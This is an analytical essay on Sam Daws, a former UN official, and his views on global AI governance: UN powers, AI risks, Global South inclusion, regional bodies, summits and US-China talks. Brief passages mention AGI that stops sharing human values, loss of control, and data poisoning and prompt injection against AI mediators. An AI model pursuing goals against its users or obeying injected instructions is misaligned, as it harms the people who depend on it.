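# Sam Daws on the United Nations and the international governance of AI

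## Sam Daws's career and his public record on AI

Sam Daws is a former United Nations and British government official who advises the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme at the University of Oxford, on multilateral diplomacy. He now works on the international governance of artificial intelligence, meaning the principles, standards, laws and institutions through which governments try to manage a technology that a few countries build and nearly all use. He came to the subject late, having spent most of a career of about 35 years working on the UN's procedures, its politics and the repeated attempts to reform it. Much of what he says about AI makes sense only if one knows about that earlier work.

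### What the UN can and cannot do

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly can debate almost anything, set the UN's budget and adopt resolutions, but its resolutions addressed to governments are recommendations that states can legally ignore. No state has a veto in the Assembly. In February 2026, as Cheney (2026) reported for the news site Devex, the UN appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) even though the United States and Paraguay voted no.

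The Security Council is smaller and more powerful. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and any of the five can veto a substantive decision. If none does, the Council can use Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, to require every state to apply sanctions, or to authorise force, in response to a threat to international peace and security. In Together First's *How to save the world* (2019), Daws describes this as the only area of clear legal coercion in the international system. World Trade Organization rulings bind the countries that choose to remain members. On most other matters, including climate and human rights, states cooperate voluntarily and can do little beyond naming and shaming those that fall short.

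The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and can convene governments, mediate, commission expert panels and make proposals, but cannot make law or order governments to act. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that António Guterres is stepping down after a decade in the post and that the public contest to succeed him opened in April 2026 with four candidates. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, so a permanent member of the Council can block a candidate.

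A binding worldwide rule on AI could therefore come from the UN in two ways. The Security Council could impose one if no permanent member vetoed it, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both hold vetoes. States could also negotiate a treaty, which would bind only those that joined.

Much diplomacy takes place in groups smaller than the UN. A multilateral body such as the UN brings many states together under common rules and gives every member a seat. A minilateral body is a smaller, selected group, such as the G7 of rich democracies, the G20 of large economies, or BRICS+, which grew out of the grouping of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Regional organisations such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) cover only part of the world, but Daws's Oxford profile places them with the UN among the more formal multilateral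 processes. In 2019, Daws held that universal membership gives a new norm its legitimacy, while states turn to smaller forums for agility. Some regional organisations, most obviously the European Union, can also place legal obligations on their members, which the General Assembly cannot do.

### From the UN to Oxford

The University of Oxford's departmental profile, *Sam Daws*, gives the fullest account of his career. He took a degree in social anthropology and a master's in international conflict analysis. His early work was at a hospice in Calcutta, a renewable energy project in Ladakh and the Quaker UN Office in Geneva, where he was working when the Berlin Wall fell. His first listed publications, from 1989 to 1991, deal with the UN's human rights bodies, the least developed countries, and developing countries' position in trade talks on intellectual property. He then started a doctorate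 at Oxford on Security Council reform but left it unfinished to work for the Secretary-General.

In that job, from 2000 to 2003, Daws was First Officer to Kofi Annan in New York. He then held several posts in Britain. He was a senior analyst of multilateral policy at the Foreign Office and a deputy director at the Cabinet Office, where he supported the Prime Minister's work as co-chair of a UN panel on what became the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 broad aims that states agreed to pursue by 2030. He was also executive director of the United Nations Association of the UK (UNA-UK), a membership body that campaigns for the UN. Most of these details come from profiles on Oxford's own sites, but a source outside Oxford gives slight evidence of his early career. In remarks that UNA-UK (2023) published, the president of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, recalled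 starting at UNA-UK as an intern thirty years before and greeted Daws in the audience as "my former boss".

Daws is probably best known among specialists for his reference works. He edited *The Oxford Handbook on the United Nations* with the political scientist Thomas Weiss, and wrote the fourth edition of *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, a manual on how the Council conducts its business, with Loraine Sievers. His shorter pieces include several on who sits on the Council and who should. These works reflect his interest in procedure, particularly which body can adopt what and with whose votes. He has no comparable background in computer science, and his formal training in AI is a programme at Oxford's business school.

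In his present role at the university, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Sam Daws*, a more recent biography, he is mapping what the UN and fourteen regional and minilateral bodies are doing about AI. These bodies include the African Union, ASEAN, the G7, BRICS+ and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping in which China and Russia are the largest members. He is looking for areas where they could coordinate policy, and for interoperability, meaning that different countries' rules work together without being identical. He is also designing Multilateral AI, a policy network for diplomats, and was formerly strategic adviser on AI governance to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva. In 2023 he helped the institute train diplomats from the Global South in AI governance at the Geneva missions of Kenya and Costa Rica.

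Daws is senior adviser to DiploAI, a start-up that uses AI to analyse regulation for global manufacturers, and he founded and directs 3D Strategy, a policy consultancy. In 2025 Wenzhou Business College in China made him an honorary professor for contributing to understanding between China and the West on AI governance. His biography discloses these ties. Readers should know about them because he comments publicly on regulation and on China's part in it, but the ties do not show that his opinions follow from them.

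### Two arguments about UN reform

Daws wrote his most developed statement on global governance for Together First, a campaign that UNA-UK co-founded. The campaign wanted to bring proposals for managing catastrophic risks to the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020. According to UNA-UK's *How to Save the World*, the campaign commissioned Daws to find out why earlier reform efforts had achieved so little. He responded with a report containing ten observations, which is listed among his Oxford publications under its subtitle, "Ten Lessons from the history of Global Governance Reform".

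Daws's central point is that proposals for reducing risks should address the obstacles to action. He found that governments already had agreed plans for most of the dangers the campaign cared about, such as climate change, pandemics and weapons of mass destruction. Conflict over interests, priorities and money, or plain denial, kept governments from carrying them out. Another list of good ideas would therefore add little. A useful proposal identifies the specific obstacle and includes a plan for overcoming it, for instance by winning over particular states.

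Daws holds that global governance consists of overlapping networks that differ from one issue to the next, so reformers have no single system to redesign. States still make nearly all the laws. They sometimes pool their sovereignty, as in the EU, but they keep the right to take it back. No authority exists that could implement a grand scheme, so "big bang" proposals without a political path to adoption are not carried out. He also saw states moving away from top-down treaties and towards voluntary arrangements. His example is the Paris Agreement on climate change, under which each country submits its own target and then comes under pressure to raise it.

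Daws therefore prefers "blending" universal and smaller bodies. Gavi, a public-private vaccine alliance, can deliver vaccines quickly, but Daws says it can do so only because all states have agreed to the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, and this universal agreement gives the work legitimacy.

The report's defence of existing institutions is its most contestable part. Daws argued that cooperation was getting worse in 2019, so anyone who replaced an institution with a coalition of the willing would probably "end up with something worse", because the replacement would attract less support. He considered an objection from the economist Milton Friedman, that people in a crisis reach for whatever ideas are lying around, so someone ought to keep radical ones alive. Daws agreed, but gave that job to universities and government research units because campaigns need results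 sooner. That division of labour seems fair, but his claim that replacements would probably be worse is a judgement about the politics of the time, and he supported it with examples of declining cooperation, not of failed replacements. The claim is also hard to apply to AI, which had hardly any institutions to defend in 2019. Daws himself treated new technology as the exception among the risks. He wrote that it had no comprehensive framework because many of the dangers were new, the technology kept changing, and much of it had military as well as civilian uses. He wanted a wider mechanism for it, and suggested that coalitions of campaigners push for treaties or codes of conduct as the building blocks.

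Two years later, Daws shifted his emphasis from institutions to trust in a short comment for the London think tank Chatham House. *Rebuilding trust is central to the UN's future* (Daws, 2021) distinguishes mistrust among the great powers, mistrust between rich and developing countries, and citizens' mistrust of governments and international organisations. Daws observes that China had invested heavily in the UN while fostering minilateral forums centred on itself, and that Western governments were divided over how to respond. He expected states from different regions to form informal groups around particular goals, and wanted Guterres to encourage smaller powers to act as bridge builders where those groups overlapped. He lists AI, alongside cyber resilience and gene editing, as a field in which China and the West needed new norms to manage their competition.

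On the divide between North and South, Daws points to African governments' frustration at their lack of "agency" in UN decisions, broken promises on climate finance and the slow arrival of COVID-19 vaccines. He proposes that developing countries lead more initiatives themselves, and that partnerships with business start outside the UN and connect to it once they have proved useful to both rich and poor countries. He offers less for citizens, suggesting Guterres's idea of a new social contract and technology that lets people check governments' promises against data, such as satellite monitoring of power-station emissions.

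### What he has said about AI

His main public statement on AI is a talk he gave on 18 May 2024 at St John's College, Oxford, to the annual conference of OxPeace, a university network for the study of peace. *Sam Daws*, his page on the University of Oxford's podcast site, lists only this recording, titled "AI and Peace and Security: the opportunities and challenges". He was given a little under twenty minutes and spoke for nearly 23, covering AI's risks, efforts to govern them, and the uses of AI in preventing and ending conflicts. Most points got a sentence or two, and he closed by remarking on how much he had left out.

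The University of Oxford publishes the written version as an uncorrected automatic transcript. "AI" often appears as "I", ASEAN as "ACM", and the UN Charter's "scourge of war" as "the sculpture floor". The meaning is nearly always clear, but the exact wording is too unreliable to support fine points about what he meant. A few weeks later, on 5 June, he was due to speak at Nuffield College on multilateral institutions and AI governance, according to the University of Oxford's events listing, *Sam Daws*. That topic is closer to his specialism, but the listing doesn't include the text of the talk.

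The remarks from 2026 are much shorter, and he made them in China or to Chinese media. In March he sat on a panel about humanoid robots at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported a few sentences from him on balancing innovation with safeguards and on Singapore's new framework for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. On 1 April the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN released a video interview with him, *A roadmap for AI governance, starting in Asia?* (2026), and a two-line summary. The technology outlet Pandaily reported on a dialogue at Renmin University in Beijing, where he discussed China's role in robotics and the digital sovereignty of the Global South. That report is undated, and its headline appears on a news aggregator's page, PulseAugur's *Ex-UN official*.

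His Oxford publication list, which runs from 1989 to March 2021, includes no work on AI. The list may be out of date, although the profile it appears in already describes AI as his main interest. No signed article by him on the subject has been found. The public record of his views on AI therefore consists of spoken remarks, most of them from one morning or afternoon in 2024, before the UN had created either of its new AI bodies.

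Daws returns to several of his older ideas in those remarks. In the OxPeace talk, his 2019 idea of networks without a centre becomes a forecast that countries will govern AI in "a patchwork way", again partly because of its military use. He also returns to the problem of a moving target, borrowing someone else's comparison of writing AI safety standards to setting design standards for a car already in motion. He expands his complaint about African agency into a much broader argument about whose values and knowledge go into AI systems. The "roadmap" may also carry over from 2019, when he thought that most global risks had one and new technology did not. By 2026, according to CGTN's summary, he thought a roadmap for AI governance "already exists", though the summary does not make clear which one he means.

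Other earlier ideas are absent, or nearly absent, from the talk. Daws no longer presents disaffected citizens as a problem for international institutions, as he had in 2021. Nor does he discuss public-private hybrids modelled on Gavi, although private companies build most of the technology. He often mentions small and middle-sized states, but makes no case for them as bridge builders between the powers. The largest omission is how to get a UN panel's recommendations adopted. In 2019 he had warned that after such a panel publishes its report, its members or allies must spend at least as long again getting governments to act on it. In May 2024 the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) was still writing its final report. Daws told the conference what he expected it to recommend, but not who would persuade governments to adopt it.

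## The risks Daws names and who should shape AI

Daws began the OxPeace talk by saying that some areas of AI would very probably disappoint, others would surprise people, and the direction of travel was "remarkably exponential". He then went through ten kinds of risk in about eight minutes. According to the University of Oxford transcript, he numbered only some of them aloud, so the divisions in the middle of this list are approximate.

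1. Algorithms, training data and the uses people make of AI perpetuate prejudice against women, ethnic minorities, LGBTQ people, and disabled, older and younger people, and can create new prejudices.
2. Training and running models takes a great deal of electricity, and chips require mined minerals.
3. Criminals, terrorists and governments can use AI for disinformation, such as deepfake videos at elections or personalised messages that discourage people from voting.
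4. AI threatens privacy and makes mass surveillance easier.
5. Armed forces may put AI into nuclear guidance and other weapons, including weapons that kill without human input.
6. AI might help someone develop biological or chemical weapons "in their own kitchen".
7. Rivalry between states could become an AI arms race, with trade wars over chips.
8. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become smarter than people and stop sharing their values and interests.
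9. The technology may fail in ways that are hard to predict, which was the subject of the British government's Bletchley summit in November 2023.
10. AI could widen the digital divide, both between countries and within them.

Daws loosely based his headings on the ethical principles for AI from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, which he called "almost a useful cheat sheet". The principles cover human rights, transparency, accountability, fairness, non-discrimination, privacy, participation, safety, sustainability and peace. He credited UNESCO with being the first international organisation to agree such principles, but the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted its own in 2019, two years earlier. UNESCO was the first body with nearly universal membership to do so.

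The checklist works well for bias, surveillance, electricity use and the digital divide, each of which breaches an obvious principle. It helps less with an arms race, where every government has a reason to ignore the principles it signed. Daws doesn't rank the ten risks by likelihood or severity, and he weighs one against another only when he discusses AGI. He also leaves out unemployment, although his introduction mentions livelihoods.

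### Too smart or too stupid

AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Daws called it a "worthwhile area to look at" but said he wouldn't spend much time on it, and he had two reservations. Talk of AGI could distract from problems that AI already causes, such as discrimination and damage to the climate. He also worried that people would waste talent and billions in funding on some branches of AI that stay "too stupid or inaccurate to be of value". He introduced this second point with the words "not that I will become too smart" (the transcript again has "I" for "AI"), but he was adding an opposite risk, not denying that AI could become too smart.

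The worry about distraction looks weaker in late 2026 than it did in 2024. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, urges Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against losing control of increasingly powerful AI. When the UN (2026) published its Scientific Panel's first report in July, it warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the panel also argued that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. This is probably the best reply to Daws, because present harms are easier to see, and a government that always deals with them first will reach the less visible dangers late. A government can correct a biased hiring system after discovering the bias, but it may not get a second chance after losing control of a powerful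 system.

The best defence of Daws is that attention is scarce, above all for small states. In December 2024 he took part in a workshop at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual open meeting on internet policy, where the trade lawyer Neha Mishra pointed out that developing countries have limited resources and may have to choose between forums (Digital Watch, *WS #97 Interoperability of AI Governance*, 2024). A delegation that can attend only one meeting loses something if that meeting is about somebody else's priorities. There is also reason to be wary of who raises the alarm about existential danger. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *AI's existential crisis* that the public pays for AI and, now that the companies building it call it an existential danger, should ask for more than economic growth in return.

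Still, Daws offered no evidence that concern about AGI crowds out concern about discrimination, and in 2026 the UN took up both. In October, three months after the panel's warning, its Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI and human rights, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. Advanced AI also matters to poorer countries, as one policy paper argues in its title, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* describes researchers, officials and companies setting up a network in New Delhi to work on the safety problems of developing countries. Daws had moved some way in this direction by the December 2024 workshop. He said that the network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, could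 help regions work together, but only if it broadened its membership and agenda to matter more to the Global South. That seems a better position than the one in his talk, because it asks for changes to safety work rather than less of it.

The warning about wasted billions is hard to test because Daws named no branch of AI and set no date. General-purpose language models, which absorbed much of the money, have clearly become more capable. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes coding tools that carry out multi-step projects with little human input, and reports that accuracy on Japanese professional exams rose from about 51% in earlier models to over 90%. Customers are also paying. Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew 48% in the quarter to September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending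 fears* (2026), although the same round of results showed a widening financial divide among the biggest spenders. Cloud sales are imperfect evidence of value, because AI developers are themselves large buyers of computing.

Webb (2026), in *Why do so many AI tools end up in the AI graveyard?*, writes that many tools never get beyond the pilot stage, and suggests that involving communities from the outset could be the key. At a conference session in New Delhi in February 2026, Robyn Scott, who runs Apolitical, a training platform for public servants, gave figures from a survey of 5,000 people. Seventy per cent of leaders had AI pilots or planned to launch them that year, but only 45% of those had any plan to evaluate them, according to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026). Daws was therefore right to expect waste, but these accounts attribute much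 of the problem to how institutions choose and introduce AI tools, which means a ministry can easily waste money even on a very capable model.

While discussing electricity, Daws forecast a huge increase in automation within "the next year or two" and, "quite soon", tens of millions of AI agents working while their owners slept, negotiating purchases and arranging travel. Microsoft found that the number of accepted code changes associated with AI agents on GitHub, a code-sharing site, rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. This is only a proxy for the number of agents, since one agent can make many changes and most may never touch GitHub. Daws had the direction and rough timing right, but the growth Microsoft measured was in software, not in shopping or travel. In December 2024 he returned to the energy problem, observing that companies had made hundredfold efficiency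 gains while AI's total electricity use kept rising. He wanted common ways to measure energy and water use, and acknowledged that companies regard such figures as commercially sensitive.

### Whose idea of a good life

Daws's case for including more of the world in AI starts from the concentration of computing power and algorithm-design talent in a few places. He called the United States and China the two real AI superpowers, with smaller clusters elsewhere in the West and in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Private companies do most of the development and have an incentive to seek profit. His premise about computing power has held up well. The Scientific Panel found that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, as The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reports.

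Daws infers from this clustering that models reflect a narrow set of countries' view of a good life, and "possibly even" that of the young, male and often white programmers who design many of them. Developers also choose uses for AI that the poorest billion might not choose. The location of a data centre does not determine a model's values, so the inference is incomplete. The people who select the training data and decide what counts as a good answer have more influence. Daws partly fills this gap when he discusses data. Women in developing countries often have less access to computers and smartphones, so they leave less material for models to learn from, and indigenous peoples' knowledge may have no digital footprint at all. He compares this with medicine, where researchers designed drugs mainly around male bodies and only later found that the drugs affected women differently. His remark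 about white programmers does not fit China well, and because China is one of the two leaders, the "narrow" set already includes two very different political cultures.

Daws concludes that global AI needs input from many cultures and ways of knowing if it is to be "robust and legitimate". The comparison with medicine supports the claim about robustness, since a system built around one group may work badly for others. Legitimacy is a separate matter because it depends on who has a say, which input alone doesn't provide. For example, a company could train its model on indigenous knowledge and still make every decision itself.

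McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, raises a similar objection to the UN's approach. A country can build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models, so wider access may deepen its dependence. Countries could respond by pooling computing resources and expertise, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends. In his talk, Daws calls for broader contributions to AI but says little about ownership.

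He also wants developing countries to help write the rules. He helped train diplomats in Geneva for this purpose, and he praised similar work by the Diplo Foundation in African capitals and the International Science Council's regional networks of scientists. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* gives a more practical argument for including them. One country that fails to stop the publication of tools for designing biological weapons could endanger everyone, so an exclusive regime will probably fail unless it expands, and states that join early are more likely to stay committed. This argument should persuade even a government that doesn't care about cultural diversity, but it supports only including developing countries in negotiations, not any particular change to the models.

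Daws concedes that drawing on many cultures creates conflicts over values, especially over women and LGBTQ people, where he describes the Global South as more conservative. His own list of risks begins with AI's bias against those same groups, and a model that learned from every culture in proportion might learn more of the prejudice he wants to remove. In the talk he goes straight on to the digital divide. At the end he calls for AI "infused with universal values of equity, fairness, transparency", but does not explain who would decide what equity requires when cultures disagree.

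Daws returned to the problem in December 2024 under the name "cultural interoperability". He accepted that countries had valid reasons to build national or regional AI, but feared that this would lead to closed blocs. His example was a liberal Western alliance and a socially conservative BRICS one, which President Putin had announced that week. He described them as "two bounded rationalities, separated by mistrust". He proposed earlier exchanges between regions and greater use of cross-regional forums. These might prevent needless divergence, but developers would still have to decide how a model should answer when a user in a conservative country asks about homosexuality.

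Daws does not resolve the conflict. One possible answer is to treat universal human rights as a minimum that no cultural input could override, and respect for human rights is the first item on his UNESCO cheat sheet. The Human Rights Council adopted its October 2026 resolution without a vote, which suggests that governments can at least agree to use the language of human rights. But states often agree on a text because each can read it in its own way, and a minimum strict enough to protect LGBTQ people everywhere would make the project less legitimate to some of the governments Daws hopes to include.

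### The pyramid of access

Daws describes a pyramid with AI at the top and electricity, which some rural areas still lack, at the bottom. In between are computers and smartphones, then an internet connection. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* uses nearly the same layers and estimates that almost four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI.

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
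| Access to electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use of generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

The gap is much larger for internet access than for electricity, and Daws's pyramid leaves out skills, where it is nearly as large. The lower layers are also far from sufficient for AI use, since nine in ten people in the North are online but little more than a quarter of working-age people there use generative AI. Language seems to be part of the explanation. The earlier Microsoft report found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Microsoft credits better local-language performance in models for some of Asia's recent growth in AI use, and Laos's share of users rose by 31% between the first half of 2025 and early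 2026. This supports Daws's view that what goes into a model affects who benefits from it.

The gap in AI use between North and South is widening in percentage points but has barely changed in relative terms. It grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026, when 28.8% of working-age people in the North and 16.2% in the South used AI, according to Microsoft figures in IT之家's *微软报告* (2026). Use grew at about the same proportional rate in both, so the South's rate was 57% of the North's at the start of that period and 56% at the end. These figures count people who have used an AI product and don't measure how much they benefited.

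### Palau, and the question in New Delhi

Daws's most concrete example of AI helping a weak state is Palau, a Pacific country of fewer than 20,000 people. Its tiny foreign ministry could use AI to summarise the entire negotiating position of the United States or China on climate change, and to draft ministers' speeches. The idea is plausible. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official who worked on its AI principles, told the New Delhi session that she had relied on whole teams for briefings and would have loved to have a repository of countries' traditional positions.

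Daws had discussed such tools with foreign ministries in the North and South, and reported their "real concern" about information security and bias. He said Pacific countries are too small to develop their own large language models, so Palau, for example, might end up using an American model on American servers to study Washington's position. The provider could see Palau's questions, and the summary could favour one side without anyone in the ministry noticing. Daws also worried that people might not know who was "pulling the strings" inside an AI system used in peace mediation, or whether someone had hacked it.

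He raised these worries in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, at a session on AI in diplomacy run by Harvard's Belfer Center. The Digital Watch transcript spells his name "Dawes", but the speaker mentions his Oxford post and his work for Kofi Annan, which identify him as Daws. He asked how to embed the cultural inputs of different societies in the data and models that inform negotiations, and whether UNESCO was working on this. He also asked what to do about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. Either could ruin an AI system meant to be a neutral mediator.

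Ramos answered only the question about culture. She said that culture is expressed through language, so models should represent more languages, and that users should always ask what sources an answer is based on. She recalled a Namibian delegate who found UNESCO's draft principles too individualistic and contrasted them with Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people exist through their relations with one another. Her example also shows a limit of her answer, since a model could be fluent in a language and still produce answers based on the idea that individual welfare is what matters. Scott mentioned a Swiss-backed model trained on more than 100 languages.

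Digital Watch's summary says Ramos recommended continual testing to detect poisoning, but in the transcript her remark about testing concerns sources and cultural representation. Michael McQuade, who chaired the session, agreed that adversarial negotiations make poisoning possible and called it "a very complex world", but nobody proposed a defence.

Another audience member asked what would happen to the balance of power if one state had an AI with complete information about the others, and the others had no equivalent. McQuade replied that AI would be a "huge element" in changing power structures. Palau gains from AI if its main handicap is a shortage of staff to read public documents, but Washington and Beijing will gain more if the advantage comes from private data and better models.

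## Why he expects a patchwork: summits, regional bodies and China

Daws does not expect any single agreement to settle who controls AI. In the OxPeace talk, he forecast a patchwork because AI's military uses make governments cautious about what they share, and because the world is increasingly multipolar, with several states holding power and none able to dictate to the rest. He concluded that most regulation would be national or regional, like the EU's AI Act. International principles would guide it, and rivals such as the United States and China would hold talks to build trust. He did not say that a patchwork would be the best way to govern AI.

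### Are his reasons good ones?

Military use explains less of the patchwork than Daws suggests. The EU's 27 members agreed on one AI law by leaving out military systems, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence. So states can share civilian rules while keeping military secrets. Military danger has also pushed states into common regimes before. The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons cover technologies with civilian uses, and both come with inspectors. AI is probably harder to inspect than uranium, which inspectors can measure, because a trained model is a file that people can copy. Inspectors could count chips and data centres more easily, but governments would have to reveal how much computing power they have, which is the sort of information Daws expects them to guard.

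His second reason, multipolarity, fits badly with his remark that the United States and China are the only two real AI superpowers. If two countries hold most of the computing power, an agreement between them on the most advanced systems would cover most of the problem. Power over rules is more widely spread, since the EU and many smaller states can set conditions for AI sold in their markets. Multipolarity therefore explains why dozens of governments are writing rules for AI in hiring or medicine. It doesn't explain the lack of a common regime for the most powerful models, which owes more to rivalry between the two governments and to American policy. In November 2026 President Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China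 Safety Coordination* (2026).

Supporters of a single strong regime can reply that some dangers, such as biological weapons, cross borders, so one lax country can endanger the rest. Each government may also fear that restraint will let a rival take the lead, and only a shared rule removes that fear. Krasodomski accepts, however, that global guardrails need both the United States and China to take part. Daws's forecast looks sound as long as either refuses. The argument for common rules is still strong for a few very dangerous systems, but it is weak for uses such as school software, where countries can reasonably differ. Daws's forecast does not distinguish between the two.

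### The regional pieces

In a survey of the world's regional bodies that lasted about two minutes, Daws described the EU's AI Act as focused on privacy, intellectual property and trade. That is misleading, because the Act is mainly a product-safety and fundamental-rights law that places heavier duties on riskier uses. The Act is unusual because most regional bodies have produced only strategies and voluntary guides.

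He said the African Union was still negotiating a continental strategy, and that the continent's pioneers were countries such as Kenya, Mauritius, Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. The Union endorsed a non-binding strategy two months later. He saw little regional work in Latin America beyond a declaration agreed in Chile, while Brazil was preparing a national law. He named Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as the big actors in the Gulf. He expected Kazakhstan's president to promote AI governance through an Asian forum on confidence-building. Kazakhstan has since passed its own AI law.

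His boldest regional forecast was that ASEAN would be "a very powerful actor". He noted that Malaysia would chair it in 2025 and the Philippines in 2026, and that both wanted to strengthen its institutions. Under Malaysia's chairmanship, ASEAN's leaders endorsed a regional AI safety network. But ASEAN's general guide to AI ethics remains voluntary, and the binding rules come from its members. Vietnam's AI law, for example, took effect on 1 March 2026, according to a Fudan University survey of new measures. ASEAN is active, but calling it powerful still seems premature.

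### What happened to the summits

The AI summit series appealed to Daws for two reasons. Governments planned to meet every six months instead of every two or three years because the technology was moving so fast, and the first summit was "a good example" of a minilateral that included China. In the University of Oxford transcript, he calls it "the UN Bletchley meeting", but the British government hosted it, and the software may have transcribed "UK" as "UN".

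| Summit | Months since the last | Who supported the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | – | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 6 | 27 countries and the EU at ministerial level; China attended but did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | 9 | About 60 countries, including China; the US and UK declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 12 | Almost 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China |

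Only the first two summits were six months apart. Switzerland plans to host the next one in 2027, so the meetings are now roughly annual, although the technology has not slowed down.

China's inclusion lasted longer, though it was never complete. On Bletchley's second day a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies on testing new models, and China took no part. In Paris the United States stayed out instead. Vice-President Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, while Britain complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The United States and China both supported the New Delhi text, but by then the gathering was no longer small and its subject had widened from safety to AI's benefits and impact. The summits kept China by giving up most of what had made them minilateral.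 This made them more legitimate by Daws's standards, but much less useful for working out how to test a dangerous model.

### China's answer to exclusion

Daws told the OxPeace audience that China was "very concerned" about being left out of bodies that write AI principles, such as the OECD. China had responded with its own Global AI Governance Initiative. It was also looking to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, BRICS+ working groups and the digital part of its Belt and Road infrastructure programme.

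Exclusion is a real grievance, but it cannot fully explain China's actions. China probably also wants influence over the rules. It isn't an OECD member and did not help write the OECD's principles, but in 2019 it joined the other G20 countries in endorsing principles drawn from them. It announced its global initiative in October 2023, two weeks before it attended Bletchley, and kept building institutions after others had included it. In mid-2026 it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, a permanent intergovernmental body that SpeakUp, a company that writes about regulation, calls "China's bid for the rest of the world". A government that wanted only to be included would have less reason to create its own organization.

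Countries cooperated more in the UN General Assembly in 2024. In March the United States led a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, in what Daws called "a very inclusive way". He said that over 130 countries co-sponsored it, "including, crucially, China". China did co-sponsor it, but the total at adoption was 123. He also said that China was consulting on a follow-up resolution about helping developing countries build their AI capacity. The Assembly adopted that second resolution on 1 July with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States.

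Both resolutions passed without a vote. They support Daws's idea that international principles can guide national rules. They also show that rivals reached agreement by covering only non-military AI and making only recommendations.

### Washington and Beijing start talking

The Oxford Martin School says diplomatic trust building is one focus of Daws's work, so talks between the United States and China matter to his argument. Four days before he spoke, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks on AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

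The talks resumed under Trump. China's foreign ministry confirmed in May 2026 that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue, according to techieray (2026), a newsletter that tracks AI regulation. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). He left chip export controls out of the proposal. A meeting that month was the first on AI within the two countries' trade talks, though Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) described it as the first of its kind. Trump and Xi then agreed to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent later said that the two sides would also share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and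 China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

As of mid-November, neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

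Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", a much narrower category. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but mentions no agreement about the military.

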